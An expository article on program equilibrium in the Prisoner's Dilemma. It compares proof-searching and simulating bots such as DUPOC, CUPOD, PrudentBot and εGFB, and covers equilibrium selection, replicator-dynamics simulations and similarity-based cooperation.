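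CIMCIC(k) has an easier task, since its proof about εGFB does not need Löb's theorem. A modest budget should be enough.

A length-limited PrudentBot also cooperates with εGFB if its threshold θ is at most 1−ε, even if it uses S and the same budget for both searches. Its second proof is only about εGFB running DefectBot, so the proof does not have to show that any search fails. The bound on θ makes the second condition hold, and the argument for DUPOC then applies to PrudentBot too. By contrast, whether a length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy is undecided.

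These arguments assume that εGFB can wait for its opponent's search to finish. Suppose its designer adds a timer and makes εGFB defect when time runs out. Cooperating instead would be exploitable, because an opponent could idle until the timer stopped the simulation and then defect. If the timer allows enough time for DUPOC's whole search, nothing changes. If not, εGFB may defect even though DUPOC cooperates, because DUPOC might find its proof too late for εGFB to copy its cooperation.

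The pair can still cooperate if DUPOC tries shorter proofs first. Let j be the greatest proof length that DUPOC can finish searching before the timer stops it. If E(k) had a proof of at most j characters, DUPOC would find it in time and εGFB would copy DUPOC's cooperation. S can therefore prove □ⱼE(k) → E(k), and Critch's theorem applies with j instead of k as the limit, as long as j grows fast enough with k and k is above the threshold.

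If j is too small, DUPOC finds no proof in time and εGFB defects unless it cooperates outright. The statement DUPOC needs to prove is then false, so DUPOC also defects, however large its own budget. The same can happen with PrudentBot. CIMCIC loses its advantage because it can no longer derive its conditional from εGFB's code alone and needs an argument like DUPOC's.

The designer of εGFB therefore has to guess how fast other people's proof searches are. One second may be plenty for a chain of 100 simulations between two εGFBs. But a search that tries every string in order, at a billion per second, would only get through strings of up to four characters in that time.

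## Conditional cooperators that fail to cooperate with one another

DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. A designer who wanted a friendlier program might reverse this and submit CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(k):
  if there is a proof of at most k characters
    that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k), defect
  otherwise, cooperate
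```

CUPOD never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects. DUPOC exploits some opponents, but none can exploit it. Critch and colleagues report that this difference led many readers to expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC.

When k is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate. Each earns 1. The pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 4 by switching to DUPOC.

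Critch and colleagues draw a parallel with institutions that cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If both reveal how they work, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling. They suggest that institutions about to become more transparent should first adopt policies that resemble DUPOC.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

With unlimited proof searches, DUPOC defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. CUPOD cooperates only if its search fails, and PA cannot prove that any search fails, since that would prove PA's own consistency. DUPOC therefore finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, and defects. To defect, CUPOD would have to prove that DUPOC's search fails, which is impossible for the same reason, so it cooperates.

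This argument does not carry over to length-limited searches, because a proof system can prove that some limited searches fail. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome would be the same but left it as an open problem. They considered an argument from symmetry, but it does not settle the question, because swapping cooperation and defection turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's without changing the part that checks proofs. For example, if the proof system codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the mirror-image statement about defection.

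Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for their proof system S, which has one symbol for each action and does not specify which symbol equals 0 and which equals 1. Swapping the two symbols throughout any proof in S produces a proof of the mirror-image statement with the same length. The swapped proof is valid because the axioms of PA do not contain the symbols, the axiom about the two actions remains an axiom, and every logical step remains valid.

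They also had to change how statements in S refer to programs. A program's code number contains neither symbol, so swapping the symbols would leave a reference to DUPOC unchanged. They therefore refer to both DUPOC and CUPOD by the smaller of their two code numbers together with the two action symbols, whose order determines which program is meant. Swapping the symbols then turns a reference to one program into a reference to the other.

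The two programs search for these statements:

```
DUPOC(k):  CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)
CUPOD(k):  DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)
```

The two statements are mirror images of each other, so either both have a proof of at most k characters or neither does. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so DUPOC would have found a proof of the false statement that CUPOD cooperates. Since S proves only true statements, both searches fail. DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of k.

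The same argument shows that any program and its mirror image take opposite actions when they meet. For example, the mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID, which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. When the two meet, CIMCIC defects and DIMDID cooperates.

The argument requires both programs to have the same budget. Neither paper considers unequal budgets, but the outcome can be worked out when one budget is far larger than the other. Suppose CUPOD's budget is j characters, and DUPOC's budget k is large enough for a proof that checks every string of up to j characters. Then k has more than j binary digits, so the statement that DUPOC(k) defects is too long for CUPOD's search. CUPOD finds no proof and cooperates. DUPOC can prove this by checking CUPOD's whole search, so it cooperates too, and both earn 3. If CUPOD has the far larger budget, DUPOC's search fails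 and it defects. CUPOD proves this and defects too, so both earn 1. These cases are purely theoretical, since even for j = 100 the larger budget would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

### CUPOD against CIMCIC and εGFB

With unlimited searches, CIMCIC exploits CUPOD. The symmetry argument does not apply to this pair because CIMCIC is not CUPOD's mirror image. PA can never prove that an unlimited proof search fails, so it cannot prove that CIMCIC defects, and CUPOD therefore cooperates. If CIMCIC found a proof that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, it would cooperate. PA could then prove that CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore that CUPOD does. But that would mean proving that CUPOD's search fails, so CIMCIC finds no such proof and defects.

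With length-limited searches there are three possible outcomes:

| Whose search succeeds | CUPOD | CIMCIC | CUPOD earns | CIMCIC earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIMCIC's** | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| **CUPOD's** | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| **Neither** | cooperates | defects | 0 | 4 |

Critch and colleagues identified these possible outcomes but could not determine which one occurs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the outcome for this pair depends on the unsolved question of how long proofs of consistency must be.

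CUPOD's result against εGFB depends on a detail of CUPOD's definition that does not matter against deterministic opponents. If CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent is certain to defect, it finds none, because εGFB always has some chance of cooperating outright. CUPOD therefore cooperates, εGFB copies it, and both earn 3. This argument, too, is unpublished.

If CUPOD instead looks for a proof that its opponent *might* defect, it defects against εGFB, which then defects with probability 1−ε. This is because a proof that εGFB might defect would make CUPOD defect, and εGFB would copy that defection unless εGFB cooperated outright. The existence of a proof would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. Two people could both describe their program as "cooperate unless proof of defection" and get opposite results against the same opponent.

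### Copying programs with opposite defaults

A similar mismatch can arise between programs that simulate their opponents. A designer who dislikes εGFB's outright cooperation might end the chain of simulations with defection instead:

```
Defect-grounded FairBot:
  with probability δ, defect
  otherwise, run the opponent's program on my own code
    and output whatever it outputs
```

The defect-grounded program always defects against DefectBot and earns 1, whereas εGFB with ε = 0.1 earns 0.9. But two copies of the defect-grounded program always defect against each other, because defection is the only action that a run produces by itself.

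Suppose player 1 submits εGFB with ε = 0.1 and player 2 submits the defect-grounded program with δ = 0.1. Let c1 and c2 be the probabilities that they cooperate:

```
c1 = 0.1 + 0.9 c2
c2 = 0.9 c1
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c1 = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, so c2 is about 0.474. The players' actual moves come from separate runs with independent random numbers, so both programs cooperate in only about a quarter of games. Player 1 earns about 1.89 on average and player 2 about 2.11, whereas two εGFBs would earn 3 each.

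Making both probabilities smaller does not help. Each chain ends with whichever outright action comes first, so what matters is how likely one is relative to the other:

| ε | δ | εGFB cooperates | Defect-grounded program cooperates | εGFB earns | Defect-grounded program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | **0.1** | 52.6% | 47.4% | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| **0.01** | **0.01** | 50.3% | 49.7% | 1.99 | 2.01 |
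| **0.1** | **0.01** | 91.7% | 90.8% | 2.81 | 2.84 |
| **0.01** | **0.1** | 9.2% | 8.3% | 1.16 | 1.19 |

Player 2 earns slightly more than player 1 in every row, but would earn 3 by switching to εGFB.

The defect-grounded program does even worse against proof searchers. It sometimes defects against an opponent that cooperates, so DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot cannot find the proofs they require before cooperating. They therefore defect, it copies them, and each program earns 1.

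The safe default therefore differs between the two kinds of program. Two DUPOCs cooperate even though they defect by default, because they find a proof and never use the default. Two copying programs always end up taking the outright action, because they have nothing else to copy.

### DIMCID always defects

CIMCIC cooperates if its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues also proposed a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent":

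```
DIMCID(k):
  if there is a proof of at most k characters of
    "if DIMCID(k) cooperates with the opponent,
     then the opponent defects against DIMCID(k)", defect
  otherwise, cooperate
```

They gave DIMCID's game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. This seems right, because CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID's cooperation would not lead CooperateBot to defect.

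Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every opponent. Let P be the statement that DIMCID defects against a given opponent.

```
1. If P is true, DIMCID's conditional is true,
   because its first half is false.
2. A proof of P therefore gives a proof of the conditional.
3. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
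5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
```

The argument does not depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID with a large budget is in effect DefectBot. DUPOC defects against any program that defects against it, so DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other. This settles another of the open problems listed by Critch and colleagues.

The same loophole has the opposite effect on CIMCIC. A proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, so no such proof can exist. Löb's theorem applies to DIMCID because a proof that DIMCID defects makes it defect.

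### Programs written against one opponent

Some programs fail to cooperate because their designers singled out a particular opponent. Duclaux and colleagues introduced DupocTrollBot(k) to test how well DUPOC copes with a targeted defector. The program searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of DUPOC(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. CwC does the reverse, cooperating with one text and defecting against all others.

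DUPOC and DupocTrollBot defect against each other and earn 1 each. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 4. So a program that never cooperates does better against DupocTrollBot than one that would have cooperated in return.

DupocTrollBot has the same weakness as CwC. A DUPOC with an extra space in its code, or a different budget, is not the program DupocTrollBot looks for, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. But DUPOC can cooperate in return only if it proves that DupocTrollBot's search fails, and that proof may be too long. CIMCIC faces the same problem, so its game against DupocTrollBot is also undecided. DupocTrollBot cooperates, and it earns 3 if CIMCIC's proof fits within the budget and 0 if it doesn't.

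These difficulties arise because DupocTrollBot uses a proof search to compare two texts. If it compared them directly, as CwC does, S could prove the result by following the steps of the comparison. With a large enough budget, both CIMCIC and the altered DUPOC would then cooperate.

### Why no program does best against every opponent

Someone can write a program like DupocTrollBot against any target. For any program X, Barasz and colleagues consider an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X earns at most 1 against this opponent, while CooperateBot earns 3 and DefectBot earns 4, unless that program is X itself. X can't be both, so at least one of them does better than X. Therefore, no program can do best against every opponent.

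This opponent identifies X by its text, so a best program might exist if no opponent could do that. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a narrower class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent bases its decision only on what PA, PA+1 and so on can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. DUPOC, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. CwC is not, because it treats two programs differently even if they always behave alike.

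There is no best program in this class either. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y ever behave differently, some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. They give no general proof, but one can construct Z as follows. Since X and Y behave differently, there is a modal agent W that only one of them cooperates with. If X cooperates with W, let Z cooperate if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with W. If Y cooperates with W, let Z cooperate if and only if it can prove that its opponent defects against W. In both cases, Z must search for proofs in a strong enough system, PA+n for some n.

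X earns at least 3 against Z, and Y earns at most 1. Swapping X and Y gives another opponent, against which Y does better than X. So for any two different modal agents, each does worse than the other against some opponent.

TrollBot is the case where W is DefectBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Even DefectBot sometimes does better than DUPOC. Against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably defect against CooperateBot, DefectBot earns 4 and DUPOC earns 1.

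Barasz and colleagues do not rule out a weaker but still useful definition of the best program, and they list finding one as an open problem.

Programs can also clash over a third program without anyone intending to punish anybody. The library of Duclaux and colleagues includes two programs that simulate how their opponents play against others:

- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
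- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with the naive copying program.

EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. TitForTatBot defects against EBot because EBot defects against CooperateBot. EBot therefore earns 0 and TitForTatBot earns 4. Their designers disagreed about whether a program should exploit CooperateBot, and neither program checks what its opponent plays against it.

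JustBot, from Barasz and colleagues, shows how an opponent can exploit this kind of indirect test. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DUPOC. A program that cooperates only with DUPOC's exact text passes this test, defects against JustBot, and earns 4. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because against modal agents it always acts as DUPOC does.

### Opponents that need a stronger proof system

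A program may also be willing to cooperate but hard to prove anything about. WaitFairBots are modal agents of this kind. The general version, for any whole number K, is:

```
WaitFairBot(K):
  if PA+K is consistent
    and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperate
  otherwise, defect
```

Here PA+0 means PA. Proving that WaitFairBot(K) cooperates requires proving that PA+K is consistent, so a DUPOC has to search for proofs in PA+(K+1) or above to cooperate with it.

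WaitFairBot(K) defects even against its own copy, because to cooperate it would have to prove in PA+K that the copy cooperates, and it cannot. It also defects against εGFB. εGFB sometimes cooperates unconditionally, but otherwise it cooperates only if WaitFairBot does, so PA+K cannot prove that εGFB is certain to cooperate.

A designer cannot solve this by choosing a stronger system, since there is always a WaitFairBot with a larger K. Barasz and colleagues state that this limit applies to every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, though they only sketch the proof, for length. CooperateBot cooperates with every WaitFairBot, but also with DefectBot.

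The same mismatch can occur between less contrived programs. The forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of DUPOC that cooperates if PA proves that *there is a PA proof* that the opponent cooperates. If PA proves only true statements, this variant is just as safe as DUPOC, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. But PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and defects against the variant. Before cooperating, PrudentBot has to prove in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and for the variant this would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for this search, it and the variant would cooperate.

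Another forum post, *yet more modal combat*, proposes a program that uses a weak proof system, such as PA, and a strong one, such as PA+1:

```
if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, defect
otherwise, if the strong system proves it, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

This program exploits CooperateBot without testing how it treats DefectBot. With PA and PA+1 as the two systems, it also cooperates with its own copy, because PA+1 can prove that the copy cooperates and PA cannot. But it and DUPOC defect against each other. If DUPOC cooperated, its search would have succeeded, and listing the steps of that search would give a PA proof that DUPOC cooperates. The other program would then defect, which is impossible because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

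### What the failing pairs have in common

By Löb's theorem, two programs cooperate if PA can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both of them to cooperate. At least one program in every failing pair must therefore break this condition, at least when searches are unlimited. (Breaking it does not always prevent cooperation. CUPOD breaks it but still cooperates with CooperateBot.)

CUPOD and the WaitFairBots do not meet the condition because their cooperation depends on a proof system being consistent. A proof of mutual cooperation would not actually lead any of them to defect, but PA cannot prove this. CUPOD would defect if PA also proved that its opponent defects, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists.

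A proof of mutual cooperation is not enough to make the other programs cooperate. DupocTrollBot defects if it recognises its opponent's text, and TitForTatBot and TrollBot consider only how the opponent treats a third program. The defect-grounded program sometimes defects at random, and the program from *yet more modal combat* takes a proof in the weak system as a reason to defect.

A designer can check whether their own program meets its half of the condition before knowing which opponent it will face. DUPOC and CIMCIC both meet their half, because each cooperates with any opponent if PA proves that both programs will cooperate. PrudentBot meets its half only against opponents that it can prove defect against DefectBot.

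## Choosing a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma as an equilibrium selection problem

A designer who knows which pairs of programs cooperate still has to decide which program to submit, and the best choice depends on what the other designer submits. The only best reply to CwC is the same version of CwC. DUPOC is a best reply to DUPOC, and DefectBot is a best reply to DefectBot. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem because the game has several equilibria, and each designer has to choose a program without knowing which equilibrium the other is aiming for.

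### Interchangeable equilibria

The problem is harmless if players who aim for different equilibria still end up in one. This happens when the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that whenever (A1, B1) and (A2, B2) are equilibria, with player 1's choice written first, (A1, B2) and (A2, B1) are too. *Equilibria Interchangeability in Cellular Games* (2014) traces the idea to one of John Nash's original papers and notes that every two-player zero-sum game has this property. Many other games lack it, which *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) counts as a drawback of Nash equilibrium.

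*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies games in which a defender guards some targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. It proves that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so there is "effectively no equilibrium selection problem". But the players may still care which equilibrium they reach. In one example, the defender earns 1 against one of the attacker's equilibrium strategies and 2/3 against another.

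The equilibria of the program game as a whole are not interchangeable. Two DUPOCs are in equilibrium, and so are two DefectBots, but DUPOC and DefectBot are not, because both earn 1 and DefectBot's designer could earn 3 by switching to DUPOC.

Oesterheld's 2022 theorem establishes that the equilibria among DUPOC, CIMCIC, PBθ and εGFB are interchangeable, given unlimited proof searches and suitable values of ε and θ. All 16 ways for two players to choose from these four programs are equilibria, and all give both players a payoff of 3, so neither designer has any reason to care which of the four the other picked.

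By contrast, each version of CwC is in equilibrium only with its exact copy. If two players each choose from ten versions, ten of the 100 possible pairs are equilibria and the other 90 end in mutual defection.

### What compatibility is worth

Suppose a program reaches either mutual cooperation or mutual defection with every opponent. If it cooperates with a share q of them, it earns 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1+2q. The examples below apply this formula and the published results to invented populations, and do not appear in any paper.

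If everyone submits CwC but ten versions are equally common, each version earns 1.2. Ten is a low estimate, since a program with ten places where a space is optional has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. If designers chose among those at random, each would earn about 1.002, barely more than DefectBot's 1.

Programmers follow conventions, so some versions will be more common than others. If 30 per cent of designers use the same layout, their version earns 1.6. One version of CwC is better than another only because more people use it.

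Now suppose that 60 per cent of designers submit CwC, spread evenly over ten versions, and that 10 per cent submit each of Oesterheld's four programs. Each version of CwC matches 6 per cent of its opponents and earns 1.12, plus a little from εGFBs that cooperate outright. DUPOC, CIMCIC and PBθ each cooperate with 40 per cent of opponents and earn 1.8. With ε = 0.05, εGFB earns 1.77, because it loses 0.03 by cooperating outright with CwC. The other four programs do much better than CwC, even though most designers chose CwC.

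In general, the four compatible programs do better than CwC when their combined share exceeds that of the most popular version of CwC (ignoring the small effect of ε). But if everyone else has agreed on one text of CwC, a lone DUPOC earns 1 while the others earn 3. A designer cannot hedge by writing a program that both groups cooperate with, because CwC cooperates only with copies of its own text.

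### Opponents outside the group

Since the four programs all earn 3 from one another, a designer choosing among them only has to compare how they do against everyone else. Against the two simplest outsiders, they earn:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3 | 1 |
| **PBθ** | 4 | 1 |
| **εGFB** | 3 | 1−ε |

If 60 per cent of opponents are among the four programs, 20 per cent are CooperateBots and 20 per cent are DefectBots, then DUPOC and CIMCIC earn 2.6 on average, PBθ earns 2.8, and εGFB with ε = 0.05 earns 2.59.

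PBθ's apparent advantage here depends on which other programs are present. TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, defects against PBθ and cooperates with DUPOC. Compared with DUPOC, PBθ gains 1 from each CooperateBot and loses 2 from each TitForTatBot, so it does better only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

Limits on proof length can reduce PrudentBot's score even more. Suppose that PrudentBot uses one proof system and one budget for both searches, and that its undecided pairs end in defection. It then earns 1 instead of 3 against DUPOC and CIMCIC, while DUPOC would earn 3 against both. Both PrudentBot and DUPOC would earn 1 against PrudentBot, so those games do not affect the comparison. Leaving TitForTatBot aside, PrudentBot then outscores DUPOC only when CooperateBots outnumber DUPOC and CIMCIC together by more than two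 to one.

For example, if 20 of 100 opponents are DUPOCs or CIMCICs and 30 are CooperateBots, PrudentBot gains 30 in total from the CooperateBots and loses 40 in total against the DUPOCs and CIMCICs. A designer who thinks the proofs are as likely to fit as not would only need CooperateBots to outnumber DUPOCs and CIMCICs combined. If PrudentBot can avoid the problem by running its second search in a stronger system, it loses nothing.

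### The equilibria of an eight-program library

Duclaux and colleagues analysed the choice among eight particular programs. εGFB and PrudentBot were not among them, and neither was CwC, so their results do not cover the whole choice that a designer faces. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, EBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and two more programs that simulate their opponents:

- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
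- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

Their payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each is one less than in the usual table, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

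| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1† | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1† | 2 |
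| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3† | 0 | 3† | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

DUPOC's games against DBot and EBot, marked †, are undecided. The table assumes that DUPOC's proof is too long to find. If the proof is short enough, both programs cooperate and earn 2.

Players may also randomise over which program they submit. Duclaux and colleagues used software to list every equilibrium of this game in exact arithmetic. They found 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can build all the others by mixing. These fall into three groups:

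| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each player can submit | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | DUPOC; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DUPOC; or 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 DUPOC; or 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 DUPOC | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 1.5 |
| **Full defection** | 4 | DefectBot; or 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 0 |

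The fractions are the probabilities with which a player submits each program. In the partial group, both players cooperate with probability 11/18.

Within each group, any choice for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any choice for player 2, so four choices per player give 16 equilibria. The equilibria in a group are therefore interchangeable, and the players only have to choose from the same group. If one submits DUPOC and the other DefectBot, they are not in equilibrium.

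DUPOC has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. CooperateBot's probability can be at most 2/3, because above that a player could earn more than 2 by switching to DefectBot, which gets 3 from CooperateBot. A player could also switch to OBot, which earns 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from TitForTatBot, so if CooperateBot's probability is exactly 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9. That leaves at least 1/9 for DUPOC, and this minimum rises as CooperateBot's probability falls.

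### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in this library, so listing the equilibria does not show which one players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of how a population changes over time. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

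Each of 1,000 simulated populations started with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every population, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent. It was the only program left in eight populations, and in 955 it survived alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three all cooperate with one another, so once the other programs have disappeared, they earn the same and their shares stop changing.

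DUPOC can spread among defectors because it loses nothing to them. If a share s of the population are DUPOCs and the rest are DefectBots, each DUPOC earns 2s on average, while each DefectBot earns 0. This advantage is tiny when DUPOC is rare, so DUPOC spreads very slowly at first.

A small disadvantage can then keep it from spreading. When Duclaux and colleagues added DupocTrollBot, which defects only against DUPOC, and the similar CupodTrollBot, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. DefectBot earns 3 from DupocTrollBot while DUPOC earns 0, and this difference can outweigh what DUPOCs earn from one another when they are rare. When CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID were also added, every population cooperated again. In the original library, if DUPOC's undecided pairs end in cooperation instead, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 were still defecting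 when the simulation stopped.

The same process would also settle the choice between versions of CwC, though Duclaux and colleagues did not simulate this. In a population of only CwCs, the most common version earns the most and eventually replaces the others. But two populations that develop separately may settle on different versions, in which case their members would defect against each other. By contrast, members of any two of the 1,000 cooperative populations would cooperate with each other, even though their mixtures differed.

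All of this assumes that unsuccessful programs can be replaced. A designer who submits a program once, for a single game against a stranger, cannot rely on replacement.

### Adding the two missing programs

One can partly work out how εGFB and PrudentBot would affect the cooperative equilibria. These calculations, too, are unpublished.

εGFB cooperates with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, so it earns 2 against all three and could join any of the cooperative mixtures. Two εGFBs are also in equilibrium by themselves, so DUPOC would no longer have to appear in every cooperative equilibrium. Adding CIMCIC has the same effect. DUPOC's minimum of 1/9 therefore reflects which programs were in the library, and does not mean that cooperation depends on DUPOC in particular.

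PrudentBot's effect depends on the undecided proofs. Duclaux and colleagues left it out of their equilibrium analysis but worked out its results against their programs. With their payoffs, it earns 3 against CooperateBot, 0 against TitForTatBot, and either 0 or 2 against DUPOC.

If PrudentBot earns 0 against DUPOC, its average payoff in a cooperative mixture is three times CooperateBot's probability. That probability is never above 2/3, so PrudentBot earns at most 2 and all the cooperative equilibria remain. If PrudentBot earns 2 against DUPOC, it earns more than the programs in the mixture whenever CooperateBot is more than twice as likely as TitForTatBot, so the mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC is no longer an equilibrium. CooperateBots can remain only if there are enough TitForTatBots to punish programs that exploit them.

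### Programs that see only part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when a program gets the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, rather than the opponent's source code. The program works out what it would do against each one and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes the program more cautious.

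Transparency is the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. It ranges from 0, when there is no information, to 1, when the information identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 corresponds to an average of 1.5 bits.

The information can also blur programs together in different ways. In one version of the experiment, a program has trouble telling apart opponents that behave alike, and in the other, opponents whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

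| Caution α | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, and below them none did. For example, with similar behaviour blurred and α = 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperates at 0.48. These thresholds apply when the undecided pairs end in defection. If those pairs end in cooperation, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

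Partial information also weakens DUPOC's protection against exploitation. DUPOC can still prove that a possible opponent would cooperate with it, but its actual opponent may be a different program.

Some information does not help programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each designer can make their program take either action without changing what the other program learns, every equilibrium without randomisation has the same outcome as one in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. For example, if programs see only how their opponents behave on some recognisable test questions, a designer can write a program that behaves well on the tests and defects in the real game.

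### Programs that see only how similar they are

More transparency helped in these experiments, but Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that full transparency leaves the players with many equilibria to choose between. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program much less information, just a single number that measures how differently the two programs make this decision.

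In their simplest example, each designer chooses only a threshold. Each program sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a separately drawn random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, each program sees 0.25 plus its error, so the first cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

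If both designers choose 1, both programs always cooperate, and with the usual payoffs each player earns 3. If player 1 lowers their threshold to 0.9, their program cooperates 80 per cent of the time, but player 2's program also responds to the difference and cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because player 2 does too, so player 1 earns 2.9. Neither player gains by choosing a different threshold, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose 1.

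It is not the only one. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and so is any pair of thresholds of 0 or below, which always defect. The equilibria are therefore still not interchangeable. But choosing a threshold is easier than choosing a version of CwC in two ways. All versions of CwC pay 3 when they match, so nothing singles one out, whereas two thresholds of θ pay each player 1+2θ, so both designers can see that 1 is best. Small mismatches also cost much less:

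| Player 1's threshold | Player 2's threshold | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1** | 3 | 3 |
| **1** | **0.9** | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| **1** | **0.5** | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **0.5** | **0.5** | 2 | 2 |

(Here θ is a threshold for difference, not PrudentBot's θ.)

The measure of difference determines which equilibria exist. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, similarity can support every outcome in which each player gets at least their guaranteed payoff, the same range that full transparency allows. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 for one agreed pair of programs and 1 whenever either player switches programs, which works much like CwC.

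More natural measures narrow the range. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does, and a program can look very different from its opponent whichever action it takes. In a symmetric game where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then earn the same in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Otherwise, the player who earned less could do better by copying the other's program. This rules out disputes over how to divide the gains, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

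Whether players reach the cooperative equilibrium can depend on where they start. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns training each network to do as well as possible against the other. When the networks started out random, all 26 runs ended at or very near mutual defection. A network benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent also cooperates with similar opponents, which a random network does not do.

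In another 28 runs, each network was first trained separately to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks cooperated almost fully after the separate training but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other.

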